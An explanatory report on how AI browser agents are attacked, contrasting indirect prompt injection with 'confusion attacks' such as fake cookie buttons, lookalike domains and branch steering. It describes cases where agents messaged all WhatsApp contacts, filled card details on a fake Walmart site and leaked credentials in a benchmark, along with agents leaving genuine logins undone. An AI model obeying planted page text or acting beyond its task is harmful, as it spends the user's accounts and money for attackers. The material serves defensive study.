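# Confusion attacks on AI browser agents and how they differ from indirect prompt injection

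## How a browser agent reads a page and acts on it

A browser agent uses a language model to read web pages and act in a browser on a user's behalf. The user types a request, such as finding and booking the cheapest return flight to Lisbon in May, and the agent clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes the task or fails. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, Claude in Chrome adds an agent to the Chrome browser, and Browser Use is a software framework that controls an ordinary browser from outside. These agents often work in the user's own session, so they are already logged in to the user's email, shopping and bank accounts.

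A browser agent's access makes it worth attacking. An attacker can plant instructions in a page so that the agent drops the user's request and carries out the attacker's, which is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker can also leave the request alone and mislead the agent about which site it is on, whose content it is looking at or which button it is about to press. Both attacks work through the view of the page that the model receives.

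### One turn of the loop

The model acts on the browser only through the harness, ordinary code that shows it the page and carries out the actions it picks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that these systems share. The agent observes the current page, chooses an action based on that observation and the user's goal, applies the action to the live page, and observes again. It stops when the task is complete, it can make no more progress, or it decides to stop. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the same cycle with a screenshot as the observation. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the steps that repeat without user input the "agent loop". Because of this loop, a request can set off a long run of clicks that no person has looked at.

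The experiments in *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, give a fair idea of what the model receives at each turn: the task, the page's address, the agent's previous action, a text version of the page with each element numbered, and a screenshot of the part currently visible.

The text version usually starts from one of two structures that the browser already keeps, the DOM or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's internal tree of all the elements that make up a page, and it can be very large. IMDb's home page has 3,355 elements with visible markup. The accessibility tree is a simplified version made for assistive software such as screen readers, and it is much easier to fit into a model's input. *Region4Web* (2026) describes how BrowserGym, a toolkit for web agents, turns the accessibility tree into text. BrowserGym drops elements with no accessible content and prints each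 remaining one as a line with an identifier, a role (such as button, link or heading), a name and a value. In a sample from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, an ordinary settings page becomes a numbered list that includes links, a search box, and buttons for favourites and notifications.

Text and screenshots each leave out parts of a page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can pick a button further down, while one working from text may already have that button in its list. Charts, game interfaces and editors that draw their own pixels never appear in the accessibility tree, so *Building Browser Agents* (2025) adds screenshots to capture them. Many agents use both text and screenshots.

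After choosing an action, the model must specify where on the page to perform it. Researchers call this step grounding, which means matching a description such as "the Submit button" to a particular element or screen position. With a text view, the model gives an identifier, as in `click [1582]`, and the harness clicks whichever element has that number. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates instead. The agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can use either method. In its interface, element references change whenever the page state changes, and coordinates are measured from the top left corner of the visible area, so they differ from positions on the full page or on a resized image.

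Mistakes happen at this stage even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* explains that if a screenshot exceeds the size limit, Anthropic's service shrinks it before the model receives it, and the model's coordinates may miss the target on the full-sized screen. The page can also change while the model generates its response, which can take seconds.

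### Origins, frames and a shop page

Browsers keep the contents of a page separate much more strictly than anything in the loop above does. On a shop's product page, for example, the shop's server supplies the heading, the price, a "Buy now" button and some customer reviews. An ad network supplies an advertisement further down, and a payment company supplies the card form below it.

The advertisement and the card form each sit in a frame, a rectangle inside the page that loads a separate document from another address. The browser distinguishes these documents by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of the address each came from. The shop's origin might be `https`, `shop.example` and 443. Two addresses that differ in any of the three have different origins.

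The same-origin policy stops code from one origin reading or changing another origin's content. Neither the advertisement's code nor the shop's own code can read the card number that a customer types into the payment frame. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the classic case of a malicious site that loads a bank's page in a frame. Even if the customer is logged in to the bank and the page is visible on the screen, the malicious site cannot read it unless the bank explicitly allows that.

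The browser assigns an origin to a whole document, but different parties may have written parts of it. If the shop loads the ad network's script directly into its own page instead of a frame, the script runs as part of the shop's document, and the browser attributes everything the script writes there to the shop. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) gives an example from a crawl of live sites, in which an advertiser's script had created a "Buy Now" button inside the site's own document and the browser treated it as the site's button. Such cases were common enough that the browser's standard attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements in the crawl.

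### What the agent's view leaves out

Here is how the shop page might look to a model, in an invented listing that follows the usual format:

```
[21] heading "Trail shoes"
[22] text "£80"
[23] button "Buy now"
[24] text "Great grip, arrived in two days"
[25] link "Buy now"
[26] textbox "Card number"
[27] button "Continue"
```

The shop wrote lines 21 to 23, a customer wrote line 24, the ad network supplied line 25, and the last two lines come from the payment company, but the listing doesn't show any of this. The model may also have the page's address, as *ANGLER*'s agents do, but one address can't show which of the four parties wrote each line. The clean-up that shortens the text can make the sources even harder to tell apart. *Region4Web* notes that BrowserGym removes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own, so content that the page's author had grouped together ends up in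 one flat list. A box around an advertisement could easily be removed this way.

A screenshot keeps the layout, which helps a little in telling who wrote what. But a frame may have no visible edge, and an advertiser can copy the shop's colours and typeface. More generally, Iqbal notes that screenshots suit people, the DOM suits scripts and the accessibility tree suits assistive software. None of them was designed to show a language model who wrote each part of a page.

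Not every agent gets the whole page in this form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven products in early 2026. The most restrictive ones passed the model limited information about the page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive let the agent use the browser much as a person would. The listing above shows the permissive case, which is also where the agent is most useful.

The listing also leaves out what each element can do. In a browser, a link navigates, a form sends its fields, and a plain paragraph does neither, whatever its text. In the listing, "Continue" on line 27 could lead to a summary page or charge the card. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about mouse clicks. One click may open a harmless tab, and an identical one may confirm an irreversible wire transfer.

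Roles and labels are only a partial guide to what an element does. Extra markup can turn a generic box into a button, and the accessibility tree omits hidden fields that the browser still submits with the form. *Building Browser Agents* suggests that a harness could block clicks on anything with "refund" or "delete" in its label without explicit confirmation. That would catch accidents, but it is weaker against an attacker who creates the element and can choose its label.

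### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a backup program might be allowed to read every file on a shared computer and copy whichever file a user names. An employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll can then name the payroll file and get a copy. No access rule fails, because the backup program has permission to read the file, but nothing checks whether the employee does too.

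A browser agent in a logged-in session acts with the user's access. When a person signs in to a shop, the shop's server gives the browser a token, called a cookie, which the browser sends back with later requests so that the server recognises the customer. The browser sends the same cookie whether the customer or the agent clicks. Jiang and colleagues remark that, for the browser, an agent is just another source of input events.

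The advertisement's code, confined to its frame, cannot press the shop's buttons or read the payment form. The agent can do both, and its input includes the advertisement's text. If that text leads the model to act as the advertiser wants, the advertiser gains access that the same-origin policy was meant to deny it. Iqbal argues that the web's older defences help little here. Sites strip executable code out of reviews and comments, but plain English contains no code and passes through. Browsers also ask for permission before a site may use the camera, and they show the site's origin in the address bar, but both measures assume that a person is looking.

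Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several of the browsers they tested, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions. Kohlbrenner said in a University of Washington article that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", even for fairly savvy users, if the browser holds their credentials. Vendors have changed their products since those tests, so the findings for any one browser may be out of date. The underlying tradeoff remains, because an agent without the user's logins would be of little use to an attacker but also couldn't do most of what people want from it.

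### Indirect prompt injection, and the newsletter that sent messages

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same input, and can mistake part of the page's text for a command. Nolan (2025), reporting for *Fortune*, describes a typical example in which a page contains instructions, invisible to human visitors, for the agent to share the user's emails.

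One case shows the whole sequence. The security company Zenity presented it at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on August 5, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* The target was ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. The researchers asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes an ordinary-looking link left under a popular post.

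The page behind the link contained hidden instructions for the agent. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already logged in, and sent the same message to every contact. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp* adds that the message invited recipients to sign up for the newsletter, so the attack could spread from one user's contacts to the next user's. Nobody broke into WhatsApp, and its encryption held. WhatsApp delivered the messages as normal because they came from a logged-in user's browser.

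This demonstration, staged by a firm that sells security for agents, proves that the attack can work but not how often it would. The researchers also examined products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and rated Atlas's protections the strongest. Zenity had reported the problem to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI answered that it had since deployed an update. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, four days after the talk, and moved its browsing abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI says the new protections moved with them.

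Atlas went to the genuine WhatsApp, in the logged-in account, and messaged the contacts it found there. The attack did not need a lookalike site or a swapped button. Gulf News reports that the planted text also misled the agent about its surroundings, so an injection can give an agent false beliefs as well as instructions. This case is an injection because the text added a new task. The user had asked for a newsletter subscription, which did not require messaging anyone. In Zingrillo and colleagues' terms, an ordinary injection adds actions that were never in the plan.

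On the shop page, an agent asked to buy the trail shoes might click the advertisement's "Buy now" on line 25, mistaking it for the shop's. The agent is still trying to buy shoes, and the advertisement contains no instructions, hidden or visible, so a filter that searches the page for planted instructions would find nothing to remove. "Confusion attack" is a working term, as the field has no settled name for this kind of attack.

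A confusion attack gives a browser agent a false belief about the page, origin or element it is acting on, without giving it a new task. The agent keeps working on its user's task but acts in the wrong place or on the wrong element.

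## What separates a false belief from an injected instruction

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy a particular kettle from a named shop for £40 or less. An attacker wants the agent to visit their own site instead, perhaps to collect the user's card details. The attacker can't change the shop's own content but has bought advertising space on its pages, and can use the ads to bring the agent to their site in two quite different ways.

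The attacker could use indirect prompt injection by putting a sentence in the advertisement that tells AI agents to open the attacker's address before doing anything else. An agent that obeys does something that buying a kettle doesn't require.

Or the advertisement could imitate a cookie notice, with a "Reject all" button that links to the attacker's site. The notice contains no message to the agent, which presses the button because the notice seems to be in the way of the kettles. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a nearly pure confusion attack of this kind by placing fake cookie notices inside advertising banners.

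Either way the agent lands on the same page. Researchers disagree about whether the route it took deserves a name of its own.

### Control flow and data flow

The sharpest version of the distinction comes from agents that write out a whole plan before they look at any page. In the system that Foerster and colleagues built, one model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a program. A separate model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is, but it cannot add a step. An invented plan for the kettle might look like this:

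```
1  open the shop's address
2  if a cookie notice is visible:
3      find its "Reject all" button and click it
4  search for the kettle
5  if it is in stock and costs £40 or less:
6      add it to the basket and check out
7  otherwise:
8      stop and tell the user
```

Lines 2 and 5 are branches. The planner includes them because it can't predict what the page will look like. Real plans have far more branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, plans in Foerster and colleagues' system averaged about 40 each, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

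Zingrillo and colleagues define two properties for this kind of agent. Control-flow integrity holds if every action the agent takes belongs to the plan made from the user's request. Data-flow integrity holds if untrusted content cannot influence which branch of the plan runs or set the security-critical values of the agent's actions. An ordinary injection breaks control-flow integrity. Branch steering, a term Foerster and colleagues introduced, breaks data-flow integrity. The attacker uses false page content to push the agent down a permitted but harmful branch of its own plan.

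The kettle agent could obey the sentence in the advertisement only if its plan had an extra line, "open the attacker's address", which it doesn't. The fake cookie notice works through the existing lines. It makes the condition on line 2 true and supplies a position for the click on line 3, and the program then runs exactly as the planner wrote it.

The branch-steering attacker can only use what is already in the plan, and has to guess what that is. Foerster and colleagues point out that the attack gets harder as it needs more false answers and as those answers must fit a specific task more closely. Cookie notices are an easy target because nearly every browsing plan deals with them, and in much the same way, whatever the user wants. Redirecting a bank transfer would take several coordinated false answers tailored to the plan for that transfer.

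Taken literally, data-flow integrity is too strict for a useful agent to satisfy. The kettle agent has to read the price from the page, and the price determines whether it goes to line 6 or line 8. A shop can therefore influence the agent by cutting its price, which nobody would call an attack. In practice, Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence lets page content determine which branch the agent takes, provided the result stays within limits the planner set beforehand. Their definition covers who can influence the agent but not whether the information the agent sees is true, which is what matters for a confusion attack.

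The kettle example is hard to place in the formal scheme. Zingrillo and colleagues list navigation to a malicious domain as a control-flow violation, while Foerster and colleagues list redirection to a malicious website as branch steering. Hanna Foerster is an author of both papers, so they probably don't disagree. The classification depends on which event counts as the action. The plan includes the click on the cookie button but not the visit it causes. A check on clicks alone will pass the fake button, but a check on the resulting web request can catch it.

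### Two questions to ask of any attack

Most browser agents don't write down a plan, so nobody can compare their actions with one line by line. Two less precise questions still apply to these agents.

- Did the agent do something outside its plan? Without a written plan, this means the steps that a sensible person would expect the user's request to involve.
- Was a belief behind a planned action false? "Belief" needn't imply anything about the model's inner life. It means whatever the action takes for granted, for instance that a button belongs to the shop's cookie notice.

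| | No false belief about the page | False belief about the page |
|---|---|---|
| **Action within the plan** | Ordinary work | Confusion attack, such as the fake cookie button |
| **Action outside the plan** | Plain injection, such as the order to open another address | Mixed attack |

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a clear case of plain injection. The attacker can write text on one page that the agent reads during its task, such as a shared document, a support ticket or a review, but cannot alter the task, the model, the browser or the service where the user is signed in. The planted text gets the agent to approve an access request that the user's task never mentioned. The approval page is genuine, so the agent can be entirely right about where it is and which button it is pressing, even though it had no reason to go there. The WhatsApp attack on Atlas belongs in the mixed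 cell because its planted text both misled the agent about its surroundings and gave it a new task.

The table's pairing of injection with control flow and deception with data flow holds for most attacks, but not all. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI to research apartments, and a listing with planted text that gets the AI to pick it regardless of the user's preferences. This is an injection because the agent obeys planted instructions, and the agent may have no false belief about the apartment. But the user asked for a recommendation, so the attack changes a value inside the plan without adding a step.

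Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar pair of questions in *When Bots Take the Bait* by studying social engineering, the manipulation of people into unsafe acts. They give each attack two scores. Environment consistency, written α, is 0 if the page's claims conflict with what the agent already knows and 1 if they don't. Intention consistency, written γ, compares the attacker's objective with the user's goal: −1 if they conflict, +1 if they match, and 0 if the objective seems to fit but goes further than the user wanted. An attack counts as social engineering when α = 0 or γ ≤ 0, which covers every combination except α = 1 with γ = +1, where the agent would just be doing the user's task.

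In this scheme, the closest thing to a pure confusion attack is α = 0 with γ = +1. For example, the user wants to enter their details, but the page comes from a misspelt copy of the bank's domain. The match isn't exact, because α measures whether content conflicts with what the agent knows, not whether it is false. A false message that fits what the agent knows, such as one impersonating a colleague from an address the agent recognises, therefore scores α = 1, just as a true one would.

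Wu and colleagues built 100 test inputs, covering 20 combinations of lure and objective under each of the five patterns, and ran them on five open-source agent frameworks. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. The frameworks used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so this result is weak evidence about current agents. The average also counts both agents that were mistaken about the page and agents that overstepped the task, so it isn't a success rate for confusion attacks alone.

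### Tricks first built for people

Fake notices and misleading buttons are much older than browser agents. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) argues that this is why security researchers overlooked them. According to the paper, earlier threat models for agentic browsers covered only indirect prompt injection and left out the web attacks that criminals had designed to trick humans. In these attacks, the agent is a confused deputy that can't tell a step of its task from a conventional web scam.

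The paper classifies 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models. The researchers implemented 18 of them and tested 14 on four major models from several vendors, and the attacks transferred between models. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form, once untrusted page content could influence an agent. The paper groups the problems into five major failure modes and concludes that agentic browsers need a new architecture before they are ready for today's web.

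Reproducing an attack on several vendors' models makes it less likely that the problem is one company's poor training, but it doesn't show how often the attack works against a deployed product with its safeguards on. Scale is one reason a human scam might get worse with agents. Wu and colleagues observe that a single page can set off thousands of identical unsafe actions, whereas people would vary in how they reacted.

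Many earlier threat models overlooked attacks other than injection, but some did not, so the claim that earlier work looked exclusively at injection is too strong. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had already listed seven classes of risk, with deceptive interfaces and indirect prompt injection as separate entries. The deceptive-interface class includes fake buttons, invisible overlays and pages that change before the agent acts. Wu and colleagues also published several months before *WAAA!*.

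### Cases that are hard to place

The wording of planted text is limited evidence of whether it injects an instruction or creates a false belief. An attacker might place a pop-up over the kettle shop's basket with a button marked "Click here to continue". That is a command, but ordinary shop pages also tell customers to enter a postcode, choose a delivery slot and agree to the terms. An agent that refused all such commands could not complete a purchase.

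If the agent presses the button expecting the checkout but lands on the attacker's site, it was following its plan but acting on a false belief. That makes it a confusion attack, despite the imperative wording. Suppose instead that the button opens a page saying that customers must install a browser extension before they can pay. Installing software is not part of buying a kettle. If the agent installs the extension, it has departed from its plan because it wrongly believed the extra step was necessary.

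Several recent attacks work in this second way. *WebTrap* (2026) presents the harmful operation as the next step of the agent's workflow and considers a run ideal when it achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's. The user gets the kettle and so has less reason to look for anything wrong. *Mind the Web* (2025) calls commands disguised as helpful guidance on the task "task-aligned injection". In these mixed attacks, a false belief leads the agent to take an extra action, which causes the harm.

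A run can also change type partway through. Many of the attacks in *ANGLER* begin with a button or link that takes the agent to another page, where more planted content is meant to make it carry out the malicious objective. The benchmark sensibly records the first click separately from the final harm, because an agent might click the lure by mistake and then ignore the instructions on the second page.

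False status notices cause the opposite difficulty, since they can do damage without containing a command. Suppose the advertisement includes a line of text, styled like the shop's own, that says the kettle is out of stock. Under the plan above, the agent goes to line 8, stops and tells the user. The attacker has steered the agent down a branch, and the shop loses a sale. If the plan had said "otherwise, try another shop", the same text could send the agent to a shop of the attacker's choosing, which would also be branch steering. But an agent with no written plan might decide for itself to look elsewhere, although the user named one shop. It would then be acting outside the request without having been told to. Whether the same false notice leads to branch steering or to an action outside the request depends on what the agent was supposed to do if the kettle was out of stock.

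It is harder to tell whether an agent's action falls outside the user's request when the request is vague. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, one of which contains misinformation that leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. If the user said to take whatever action is needed, it's hard to name any action that is clearly outside the request, even though sending bank statements to a stranger looks like one. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions because a broad request makes the model easier to mislead. A specific request also makes it possible to tell afterwards whether the agent did something it wasn't asked to do.

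Forms with misleading labels are hard for another reason. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) explains that an agent takes an element's label from attributes in the page's markup, so an attacker can change what the agent reads without changing what a person sees. Iqbal describes an input field whose placeholder, the grey hint inside an empty box, contains a request for the agent to type in data that belongs to someone else on the page.

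Suppose the advertisement at the kettle shop's checkout contains a box with the hint "Card number". The agent's plan includes typing the card number once, into the payment form. An agent that types it into the advertisement's box instead has suffered a confusion attack, because the action and the value are right but the place is wrong. If the hint asks for the user's email password, typing it is not part of buying a kettle, whatever the agent believes about the box.

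Fields for a phone number or a date of birth fall in between. Wu and colleagues assign such cases γ = 0, and their examples include a membership sign-up that asks for a bank card number. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a kettle purchase should require a date of birth. The answer has to come from the user or from a rule set before the agent started, not from the page, because the attacker may have written it.

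An attack's technique doesn't determine its category either. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes attacks that alter a screenshot's pixels to steer an agent towards a task of the attacker's choosing, which adds to the agent's plan. Foerster and colleagues altered the pixels of an advertising banner without adding to the plan; the change made the perception model return false coordinates for an element the agent was already looking for.

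### The case for calling all of it injection

Many papers don't distinguish false beliefs from injected instructions. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* describes prompt injection attacks as aiming to put malicious content into web pages, which would cover a fake cookie notice as well as an instruction. *ANGLER* has separate categories for pop-ups, distractions and advertisements but calls each of them a kind of injection. The broad name does little harm there, because the benchmark only counts an attack as successful if it achieves something that the user's goal did not authorise. But an attack that left the agent doing just what the user asked, based on false information, could go uncounted.

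Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) groups attacks by their cause. The security firm attacked several agentic browsers, with results ranging from spreading false information to leaking data between sites, and traced all the attacks to inadequate isolation. This grouping is more useful to an engineer who can fix the isolation than one based on what the agent believed.

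OpenAI makes the most developed case for treating socially engineered attacks as prompt injection rather than as a separate class. In 2025 it defined prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI", and *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains its reasoning. Early injections could be as crude as a direct order edited into a Wikipedia article. Models learned to resist those, and attackers responded by adding pretexts. OpenAI's example, which external researchers reported in 2025, is an email about a company restructuring. In it, the attacker asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system" and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request.

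That email contains an order and a lie, and neither would achieve much without the other. OpenAI argues that filtering out such messages is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It prefers an approach modeled on how companies manage customer service staff. A company assumes that some customers will fool its staff, so it caps the refunds they can give. The cap limits the loss whether the customer lied about a late parcel or threatened the employee.

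A more basic argument for a single category is that injection is itself a kind of false belief. An agent that obeys planted text has in effect mistaken the page's author for its user, and it wouldn't have obeyed if it had known who wrote the text. On this view, an order and a fake button in an advertisement both succeed because the agent is wrong about where something came from.

This account is correct but incomplete. It explains why a reliable record of who wrote what would help against both attacks, but the two mistakes have very different consequences. If an agent mistakes an attacker for its user, the attacker can tell it to do anything it is able to do. Mistaking an advertisement for a cookie notice only makes the agent press one button, so the attack works only if that press leads to what the attacker wants.

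OpenAI wrote that injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved, and The Decoder called the comparison misleading. Kohlbrenner was more cautious in the University of Washington article, saying that "to some extent" these are attacks one would use on a human, tailored for machines. The comparison fits the fake cookie button rather well, since the button might fool a person too. It fits an instruction in invisible text much less well, since few people would message all their contacts because a web page told them to.

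*Harness Matters* (2026) uses separate names, prompt injection and deceptive web design, for what it regards as the main practical risks that web pages pose to agents. Wu and colleagues go further and describe their social engineering attacks as working without any prompt injection. None of these usages is wrong, and no experiment could settle the choice between them. The choice should depend on whether using the broader name will lead someone to pick the wrong defence.

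### When the name changes the defence

Using the broader name for both attacks is sometimes harmless. In the kettle example, both end with a request to the attacker's domain. If the harness allows the agent to contact only the named shop and its payment company, both fail, whether the agent was obeying an instruction or was mistaken. The same goes for a spending cap, or for leaving the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then blocks it or asks the user, regardless of why the agent is sending it.

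Other defences work only against instructions. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Even if that training worked perfectly and the kettle agent never followed an instruction written on a page, it would still have to believe much of what pages show it, such as the price, the stock level and the presence of a cookie notice, or it couldn't shop. The fake notice would therefore still work. A filter that searches for planted instructions has the same limitation, and Jones and colleagues say that existing guardrails, which focus on injection and response filtering, are ill-equipped to detect interface manipulation.

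Separating the planner from the page gives a much firmer guarantee but has a similar limit. It makes actions outside the plan impossible by construction, yet Foerster and colleagues' fake cookie notice still worked. Someone who classed that notice as an injection, and then read that the design prevents injection, would wrongly conclude that the design stops it.

*The Verifiable Action Card* reports that deployed agentic browsers have converged on asking the user before an irreversible action. After a plain injection, the question will often look odd. A user who wanted a newsletter has a fair chance of noticing when asked to approve a message to every contact. After a confusion attack, the question may be exactly the one the user expected, such as whether to buy a kettle for £38. The dialog helps only if it shows the real seller and price, because a user who sees only what the agent believes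 will approve the mistake.

Limits on what the agent can do can fail here too. Zingrillo and colleagues describe a checkout request that contains only the item's identifier, not the total. The agent has to read the price off the screen, and it may not be able to tell the shop's price from a similar-looking figure in an advertisement or a review. If a planted figure says £38 when the kettle costs £90, the condition in line 5 of the plan is met and the agent checks out. The request orders the right kettle from the right shop through the right form, so a limit on destinations would not block it.

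## Fake sites and lookalike addresses

An attacker who can't change a shop's pages can still copy them to an address the attacker controls. The copy's checkout form then sends the customer's card number to the attacker. Criminals already do this to people on a large scale. Malwarebytes' *We found 120 fake Walmart stores trying to steal your credit card* (2026) advises shoppers to look at the address bar before paying, because a genuine Walmart sale won't lead to an unfamiliar `.shop` domain. When an agent does the shopping, there may be nobody checking the address bar.

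The agent can reach a copy of a real site through an email, an advertisement or a search result. It can then judge which site it is on by the logo, layout and product names, all of which the attacker can reproduce exactly, or by the address, which the attacker can only imitate.

### The fake Walmart

*Scamlexity*, by the scam-protection company Guardio, describes the best-known test of an agent on a fake shop, which the press reported in August 2025. Guardio built a fake Walmart site with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI website builder. The testers opened the site themselves, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, and told Perplexity's Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Comet found the watch, added it to the cart, and filled in the browser's saved address and card details without asking for confirmation. Google Safe Browsing, which warns about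 known dangerous sites, was active but did not block the page.

Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but gives no count. Comet sometimes refused, sometimes asked the user to finish the checkout, and sometimes completed the purchase. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* adds that Comet filled a cart in the outlet's own shopping test but would not enter payment details. Comet could therefore make this mistake in 2025, but Guardio's account doesn't show how often it did.

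The instruction also didn't name a shop, so Comet could have bought the watch without judging whether the site was Walmart's. Guardio's other phishing test is a better example of mistaken identity. The testers posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, with a link to a phishing page run by real criminals. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then prompted the user to enter their bank login and helped fill in the form. The user never saw the sender's address or the link, and had some reason to trust a page their own browser had opened.

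### How to read an address

The part of an address that shows who controls a site is the registrable domain, the name that somebody had to register. To find it, take the text between `//` and the next slash, drop any port number, and read from the right. The ending comes first, such as `com` or `co.uk`, and the registrable domain is that ending plus the one label to its left. In these invented addresses, `.example` and `.test` play the part of `.com`:

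```
https://shop.example/checkout
https://pay.shop.example/checkout
https://shop.example.pay-portal.test/checkout
https://pay-portal.test/shop.example/checkout
https://shoop.example/checkout
```

The shop controls the first two addresses, because the owner of `shop.example` can put any subdomain in front of it. Whoever registered `pay-portal.test` controls the next two, and can use `shop.example` as a subdomain or as a folder name after the slash without the shop's permission. The last address is a misspelling that anyone could have registered.

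Someone reading the address from the left sees the shop's familiar name first and may stop there. Code can make a similar mistake, for instance if an allowlist only checks whether the address contains that name.

### CredLeakBench

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give passwords and other personal data to the wrong site. The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers, and assigned each an official address. They gave agents made-up account details and directed the agents to login pages in a closed test environment. The agents saw each page's address, text and form fields but no screenshot, so the benchmark doesn't test the effect of a convincing logo.

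Each phishing page had one of eight faults:

- a one-letter misspelling, such as `meridian-reenue.example` for `meridian-revenue.example`
- a lookalike character in place of an ordinary letter
- the right name with the wrong ending, such as `kestrel-credit.invalid` for `kestrel-credit.example`
- the service's name as a subdomain of an unrelated domain, such as `orchard-market.example.sso-gateway.test`
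- a bare numerical address in place of a name
- one service's branding on another host
- the correct host over unencrypted `http` instead of `https`
- a certificate warning before the login form

Every phishing case had a matching legitimate case that used the official address, so an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything. The researchers counted a leak only when the server's log showed that the agent had submitted real values from the account data.

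In the main test, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. Each of the seven models ran three times through 512 scenarios, half of them phishing. The request had three versions. The neutral version contained only the instruction to sign in, the cautious version added an instruction to check first that the address belonged to the service, and the pressured version added urgency, such as a warning that the account would lock in ten minutes. The table gives the percentage of phishing runs in which the agent leaked data. Its last column instead gives the percentage of genuine logins that the agent left undone after a cautious request.

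| Model | Leaks, all wordings | Neutral | Pressured | Cautious | Genuine logins left undone, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 44.3 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 56.2 | 35.9 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 9.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 19.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 1.6 |
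| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 68.2 | 22.4 |

Cautious wording reduced leaks for every model, but several then failed to complete many genuine logins. Gemini 3.6 Flash cut its leaks by two thirds without abandoning any genuine logins. Surprisingly, pressured wording lowered leaks for six of the seven models compared with a neutral request. Urgency may lead a model to associate the request with scams, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. A fourth wording, from a user who assumes the link is fine, gave results close to those of the neutral request for most models.

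In half of the scenarios, nobody told the agent the service's official address, and it could not have learned the address in training because the service doesn't exist. An agent looking at `kestrel-credit.invalid` had no way to know that the genuine site ends in `.example`. A model probably knows Walmart's address, so these rates are a better guide to how agents handle fake sites for small local shops than for household names.

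The unencrypted pages also raise the totals. Agents leaked data on 81% to 94% of them, depending on the model. Sending a password over plain `http` is a mistake, because someone on the network could read it, but these pages had the right host name, so the agent wasn't at a lookalike address. Averaging the published rates for the other seven faults gives about 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, down from 19.9%, and about 23% for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 31.2%.

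Some models seemed to find certain kinds of address harder to judge. Opus 4.8 leaked on 9.4% of misspelt domains, 21.9% of misleading subdomains and 34.4% of bare numerical addresses, which a person would probably find the most suspicious. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, had a leak rate of exactly 37.5% on five of the eight faults. If it were misreading addresses, some kinds would probably fool it more than others, so it seems more likely that it often doesn't check the address at all. Ahmed and colleagues likewise conclude that agents rarely verify a destination unless prompted, and treat a link from the user or an email as authorised.

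Agents that logged in to a phishing page usually carried on. Some scenarios added a "verification" page that asked for identity and financial details, and agents filled that in too.

### Inboxes, and finding the real site

In another part of the benchmark, the user asked the agent to sort through an inbox and never mentioned signing in. One message among the unrelated emails linked to a login page, either genuine or fake. Every model leaked less often than in the main test. Both Claude models leaked in 1.8% of phishing runs, GPT-5.6-luna in 20.3% and Qwen3.5-9B in 40.1%.

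Much of this improvement came from leaving requests undone. Opus 4.8 failed to carry out 88.3% of the genuine ones. The benchmark counts these as false refusals, which seems harsh because a user who asks for a tidy inbox may prefer to handle logins personally. Pressured wording had no consistent effect here, raising leaks for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-luna and lowering them for four other models.

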